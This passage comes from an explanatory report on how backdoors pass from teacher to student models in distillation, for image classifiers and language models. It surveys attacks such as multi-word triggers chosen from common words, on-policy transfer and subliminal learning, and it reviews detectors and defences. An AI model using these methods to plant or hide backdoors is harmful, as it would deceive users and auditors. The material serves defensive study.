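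Most alarms would also be false. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 photographs submitted in a day carry SCAR's trigger, and the two models disagree on 5% of the clean ones. The comparison would flag about 98 triggered photographs and 4,995 clean ones, so only about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

Counting the disagreements by class makes the test much stronger. The student would label all 98 triggered photographs "aeroplane". If the 4,995 ordinary disagreements are spread evenly over ten classes, about 500 would also be "aeroplane" answers, and random variation would usually change that by about 22. An excess of 98 is more than four times as large, so the firm could tell that something was wrong with the student, though not which photographs had triggered the backdoor. The firm could also do this by sending only one photograph in a hundred to the server, but collecting the same amount of evidence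 would take 100 days.

The comparison can also help before release, when the firm has no triggered pictures. An inversion search looks for the smallest pattern that sends the student's answers to one class. A modified search could also require that the pattern leave the teacher's answers unchanged. This would mostly exclude ordinary universal adversarial perturbations, which tend to mislead both models, but should favour SCAR's pattern.

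This suggested method has not been tested. A small student may well be easier to mislead than its teacher even if nobody has tampered with it, so the search could find patterns for clean pairs too. The firm would have to run the search on control students and their teachers to learn how small a pattern must be to count as unusual.

### When the teacher obeys the trigger too

Measuring disagreement between the two models doesn't help detect an active backdoor that the student has copied from its teacher. In *BackWeak*, the ResNet-34 teacher misclassified 99.97% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and one of its MobileNet-V2 students misclassified 97.5%, so they disagreed on only about 2.5%. On clean pictures, they could disagree on between 1.8% and 22.2%.

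Comparing the models fails even more clearly on the frequency trigger of Lee and colleagues. The ResNet-50 teacher assigned every triggered picture to the target class and its ResNet-18 student assigned 96.7% of them, so the two disagreed on about 3.4%. Their accuracies on clean pictures were 74.6% and 70.1%, so they must have disagreed on at least 4.5% of those. A firm that trusted pictures on which both models agreed would have trusted triggered pictures more often than clean ones.

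An attacker who controls the teacher can therefore leave the backdoor inactive there, so that an audit of the teacher has little to find, but the student's outputs will then differ from the teacher's when the trigger is present. If the backdoor is active in the teacher, the two models' outputs will match, but an audit of the teacher has a chance of finding it. That chance may be small, since BackWeak evaded SCALE-UP. A firm that both audits the teacher and compares it with the student still leaves an attacker fewer options than a firm that does only one.

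The comparison covers more cases if the firm adds a control student trained on trusted data, with either a trusted teacher or no teacher. The table shows what the firm should expect when it applies the same pattern to all three models. These expectations follow from the definitions of the attacks and the results above, but nobody has tested the comparison as a procedure.

| Source of the student's error | Teacher's answer | Control student's answer |
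| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned data, clean teacher | Correct | Correct |
| SCAR, if it plants a dormant backdoor | Correct | Correct |
| SCAR, if its pattern is a strong perturbation | Correct | Wrong |
| Active backdoor in the teacher, as in BackWeak | Wrong | Correct |
| Weakness common to untampered models | Wrong | Wrong |

The student is wrong in every row. In each of the first four rows, at least one of the other two models gives a different answer. In the last row all three models agree, so comparing them will not reveal the weakness. The firm can find it only by measuring how often the reconstructed pattern makes the student give a wrong answer.

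## Distilled language models

Suppose the firm also wants its app to answer questions about plant care, so it downloads a large language model and distils it into one small enough for a phone. This student can also acquire a backdoor from its teacher or its data, but backdoors spread differently through text, and some detectors for image classifiers do not apply.

### Responses and triggers without fixed classes

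A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A backdoor's target is usually a kind of response, such as a refusal, harmful advice, insecure code or an answer in French. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that get this kind of response, and researchers often use another language model to judge whether a response qualifies. They also report the false trigger rate, which is the share of prompts without the trigger that get the same kind of response.

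A trigger can be a rare word, a phrase or a topic. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites some attacks triggered by a set of short strings spread over a conversation and others triggered by fine-tuning the model.

The class-by-class search that Neural Cleanse uses doesn't carry over to text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that such methods work poorly with vocabularies that often exceed 32,000 tokens. Searching once per token would cover only the first token of the response. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible responses of 12 tokens, the length of the refusal that Sumit's group used as a target for two of their three model families. The trigger is also harder to find, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, and a trigger that is a topic has no fixed wording.

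There are three main ways to distil a language model:

- **On sampled text.** The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as if they were labels.
- **On token probabilities.** The student matches the teacher's probabilities at every position of a fixed text. This is closest to the distillation of image classifiers.
- **On-policy.** The student writes its own response to each prompt, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every position in that response.

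Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, write the on-policy loss for a prompt $x$ as the average of

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

over responses $y$ that the student writes. Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_{<k}$ is the part before token $k$, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The student comes first in the divergence, whereas the teacher came first in the loss for images. This order mainly penalises the student for choosing tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

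### When the trigger words occur in the distillation data

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* first tested six existing backdoors that make the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. The researchers distilled each backdoored teacher into a clean copy of the same model, using the teacher's token probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They then tried 300 harmful requests.

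| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | A rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA | Any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Sleeper | A phrase stating the year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI | A topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| RLHF-p | A word at the end of the prompt | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

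The triggers had almost no effect on the students. But five of the six backdoors were already weak in the teacher, so only the last row shows a strong backdoor disappearing in the student. The teacher in that row also complied with 12.7% of harmful requests without the trigger, which a careful buyer might have noticed.

These triggers hardly ever occur in Alpaca, so the paper's own attack, T-MTB, uses a trigger made of several words that are each common in the expected distillation data but rarely appear together. Each word slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities towards the target behaviour, and the student learns these shifts from ordinary prompts. Image triggers that already occur in clean photographs rely on the same idea.

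The next table shows 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 students distilled from 8-billion-parameter teachers. The attacker chose the trigger words with Alpaca in mind. One version of the backdoor produces harmful answers, and the other produces answers in French.

| Distillation data | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, without trigger | Harmful, clean teacher, no trigger | French, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
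| Alpaca (general) | 23.9% | 1.9% | 10% | 62.8% |
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 7.8% | 2.2% | 9% | 13.4% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.9% | 2.3% | 9% | 50.2% |
| OpenMathInstruct2 (mathematics) | 24.0% | 15.8% | 20% | 10.6% |

The French backdoor clearly reached all four students, since students of a clean teacher never answered in French. The evidence for the harmful version is less convincing, because on ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca the trigger only made the student about as compliant as an ordinary student is without a trigger. But when the attacker chose words with three datasets in mind, the success rate on ShareGPT rose to 59.9%.

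The full trigger, all three words together, appeared in 128 of the Alpaca prompts used for distillation. To test whether this mattered, the researchers added prompts with all three words first, then those with two, then those with one. Most of the transfer came from the prompts with a single trigger word, which were far more numerous.

The paper describes the attack as robust to how the user trains the student, but a higher learning rate raised the harmful student's success rate from 23.9% to 59.6%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 60% to 51%. When the student was trained with LoRA, which trains small added weight matrices, a higher learning rate raised the success rate from 23% to 48% but lowered the MMLU score by only two points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the increase.

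### Sampled text and token probabilities

These students had access to the teacher's probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether the teacher's text alone is enough to transfer the backdoor. Their teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. The students trained on 3,000 ordinary questions from the Dolly dataset, with no examples of the backdoor. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the students refused.

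| Teacher and student | Sampled text, common-word trigger | Token probabilities, common-word trigger | Token probabilities, rare-word trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, same model | 3.0% | 69.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-4B, same model | 1.5% | 85.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-4B, Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% | 17.0% |

The sampled text contained no sign of the backdoor, because the teacher refuses only when the trigger is present. The teacher's full output probabilities can show a slightly higher chance of refusal even when it writes a normal answer.

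The last column is surprising because earlier work had found that rare triggers do not reach the student. Part of the explanation may be how researchers count refusals. When Mansurov's group counted only responses that contained the exact target sentence, every student scored 0.0%, including the one that scored 85.5% with the judge. The students had learned to paraphrase the refusal. Sumit and colleagues found almost no backdoor in students whose data contained no triggered prompts, but they counted only responses that begin with the exact refusal, so they could have missed paraphrases. Most of the results from Mansurov's group come from a single training run, and repeating the training would show how stable the 41.5% is.

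Text sampled from the teacher transmits a backdoor if some of the prompts contain the trigger, because the teacher's refusals then appear in the text. In the experiment by Sumit's group, the smallest student refused 62% of triggered prompts after training on the teacher's text alone, compared with 95% when it also matched the teacher's probabilities.

A firm that doubts its teacher therefore has reason to distil on sampled text and to keep unusual strings out of its prompts. It may not lose much by ignoring the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov's group also trained teachers on the questions in GPQA, a difficult science test, and students averaged 31.06% whether they learned from the teacher's text or its probabilities.

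### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes all the responses, so the firm has no teacher-written text to inspect. Fu's group used about 10,000 prompts and varied the share that contained a trigger. Their main backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and all their teachers had attack success rates of at least 85%. When only 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' attack success rates were 32–72% across four teacher-student pairs, the largest of which was Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B.

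The researchers also compared ways of distilling Llama-3.2-3B into a clean copy of itself, with the trigger in 2% of prompts.

| Method | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-policy | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Token probabilities, teacher first in the divergence | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Sampled text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Token probabilities, student first in the divergence | 53.3% | 16.7% |

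The last method uses the same divergence as the on-policy method but trains on fixed text written by the teacher, so the on-policy method's higher rate comes from training on the student's own responses.

Fu and colleagues deleted every harmful response before the teacher scored it, and the backdoor still spread. It therefore doesn't depend on the teacher reinforcing harmful responses that the student wrote by chance. They then took pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger word and replaced the teacher's two sets of probabilities with their average. The gap between the student's attack success rate and its false trigger rate fell almost to zero. So the student learns the backdoor from the difference between the teacher's probabilities for the two prompts, even on harmless text.

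They also measured how far the student's activations at one middle layer moved, over its 150 training steps, in the direction that marks the backdoor in the teacher. This distance grew throughout training, and the gap in behaviour broadly grew with it. A firm would need to know the trigger to monitor its own student this way.

Their defence, Difference Gated Distillation, doesn't require that knowledge:

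1. Find the uncommon words in each prompt and replace them with synonyms.
2. Let the student respond to the original prompt.
3. Have the teacher score the response twice, once with each version of the prompt.
4. Wherever the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, train the student on the set for the reworded prompt.

The defence cut the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0% and the false trigger rate from 15.8% to 5.0%. ONION, an older defence that removes words that look out of place, left them at 30.8% and 21.7%. The trigger had a similarly small effect after either defence, with the attack success rate 10 percentage points above the false trigger rate after the first and 9 points above it after ONION.

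A strict threshold also discards useful teaching. The student scored 59.8% on MMLU at the recommended setting, compared with 64.3% at the loosest setting, where the attack still succeeded 40% of the time. The paper reports no score for an undefended student, so it is unclear how much the defence lowers the score overall. The defence also leaves common words unchanged, so it would probably miss a T-MTB trigger. A topic used as a trigger would also survive the change of wording.

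### Whether these results apply to a verified teacher

The teachers in all these experiments had active backdoors, so the results apply to a teacher verified as clean only if the audit missed a backdoor. None of the papers reports testing its teachers with a backdoor detector. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* checks only that the teachers seem normal in ordinary use. The Llama 3 teacher with the harmful backdoor lost two points on MMLU, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 55% to 46%. A buyer who knew the original score might have become suspicious.

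As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment with a clean language-model teacher and poisoned prompts. If the attacker controls only the prompts, a clean teacher should answer those containing the trigger normally, which would teach the student to ignore it. Ma and colleagues backdoored the student of a clean image classifier by using pictures that the teacher already misclassified. Whether prompts can be used in the same way is an open question. An attacker who can also supply the responses doesn't need the teacher, and Sumit's group showed this with students trained without one.

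### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported another way for a trait to pass from teacher to student, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered the data. According to Mansurov and colleagues' summary, the effect requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model.

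A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The part of this change that points along Δ is proportional to

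$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to the trait, never moves the student away from the teacher's weights. If the models start from different weights, the two copies of J differ and the result can be positive or negative. The calculation holds only for small changes, and it doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to show the trait.

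In later work, Schrodi's group traced subliminal learning to a small set of tokens, and Blank's group traced it to a single steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's activations. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits pass to students in clusters, although the effect on any single trait varies a lot. It also cites two studies that found subliminal learning brittle.

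Mansurov's group tested number sequences on both kinds of hidden property. A Qwen3-0.6B student scored 56.3% on ARC, a school science test, after training on numbers from a teacher that had been trained on ARC, and 47.4% after training on a clean teacher's numbers. The teacher was a larger Qwen model, so this result appears to conflict with the requirement that teacher and student share a starting point. On GPQA the difference was only 1.5 percentage points, or three questions out of 198.

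Students did not acquire the refusal backdoors from training on numbers sampled from the teacher. None refused more than 5.5% of triggered prompts, about the same rate as before distillation. A backdoor has little effect on the teacher's probabilities when the trigger is absent, whereas a trait such as liking owls can alter them almost everywhere. But when Gemma-4B was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences, its refusal rate rose from 5.5% before distillation to 35% on prompts with one of the triggers, which was itself a number.

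A firm therefore can't make distillation text safe by deleting whatever looks suspicious, because the text may contain nothing suspicious. Starting the student from a different base model should help against subliminal learning, but it does not stop every backdoor. The French backdoor in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from another company, and worked on 68.6% of triggered prompts.

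*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes examining the student's weights instead of the text. Averaging the weight changes across students trained on different datasets from the same teacher should mostly cancel the changes specific to each dataset, leaving what the teacher adds every time. The method assumes that the trait being sought affects everything the teacher writes, which is unlikely for a backdoor that needs a trigger.

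### Reconstructing a trigger from a language model

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and Bullwinkel's group at Microsoft uses this to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour.

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 continuations. These often reproduce training examples, including poisoned ones.
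2. It extracts fragments that recur in the continuations.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, the model becomes unusually certain of its response, and the response differs greatly from the normal one.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

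*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The result on clean models is weaker than it looks, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in eighteen. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code. AI News adds that the scanner outperformed two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, but focuses on fixed triggers.

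Triggers defined by topic are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. Even when they already knew what the backdoor does, Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers defined by meaning only for toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

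The scanner may also be a poor fit for distilled students. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. A student that learned a T-MTB backdoor from the teacher's probabilities has never trained on such examples, so it has none to reproduce. The teacher has trained on them, so a firm should run the scanner on the teacher as well and try any trigger it finds on the student, though nobody seems to have tested this.

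Other detectors examine the weights. The one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* caught every backdoored model, but the lowest score for a backdoored Qwen model was only 1.34 times the threshold, and that threshold came from a single clean model. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models in its first test but also marked all five clean ones "suspicious".

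### Activation probes and behavioural tests

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a running model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites linear probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 99%. Some were trained without the trigger. But they can detect a backdoor only when a prompt activates it, so, like the perturbation tests for images, they are better suited to monitoring a student in use than to checking one before release.

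*LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using individual features extracted from the activations, though the researchers knew the triggers. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the response, so switching it off may not disable the backdoor.

Behavioural tests need only the model's responses. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each response back to the model as the next prompt, in the hope that it would eventually produce its own trigger. Across six backdoored models, this happened in 23 of 1,067 rounds (2.2%), while clean models produced two false alarms in 1,185 rounds (0.17%). Repeating the same prompt found ten triggers in 1,200 rounds and raised no false alarms. Feeding responses back failed on Llama-3.2,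 where it found one trigger in 190 rounds on the backdoored model and two false ones in 193 rounds on the clean model.

Distillation can make a backdoor harder to discover by accident. Sumit's group trained Llama teachers to refuse prompts that ended in a two-letter trigger, but the teachers also refused 71% of prompts that ended in a different two-letter string. Their students refused only 6% of those prompts, but still refused 97% of prompts with the real trigger. A tester who tried random strings would have found the problem much sooner in the teacher than in the student.

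The trigger's position also affects how often the student refuses. When the trigger was in the middle of the prompt, the three Gemma teachers refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time, but their students refused only 10–14% of the time. With the trigger at the end, the students refused 85–88% of the time. A firm that found the trigger in the teacher but tested it on the student only in the middle of prompts could wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor. Sumit's group therefore recommends testing both models on the same prompts, with the trigger in several positions and with similar strings for comparison, and training a control student without the teacher.

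Only one of these tests is known to have used distilled students, and it started from a known trigger. No published detection rate for unknown triggers is known to come from a distilled language model.
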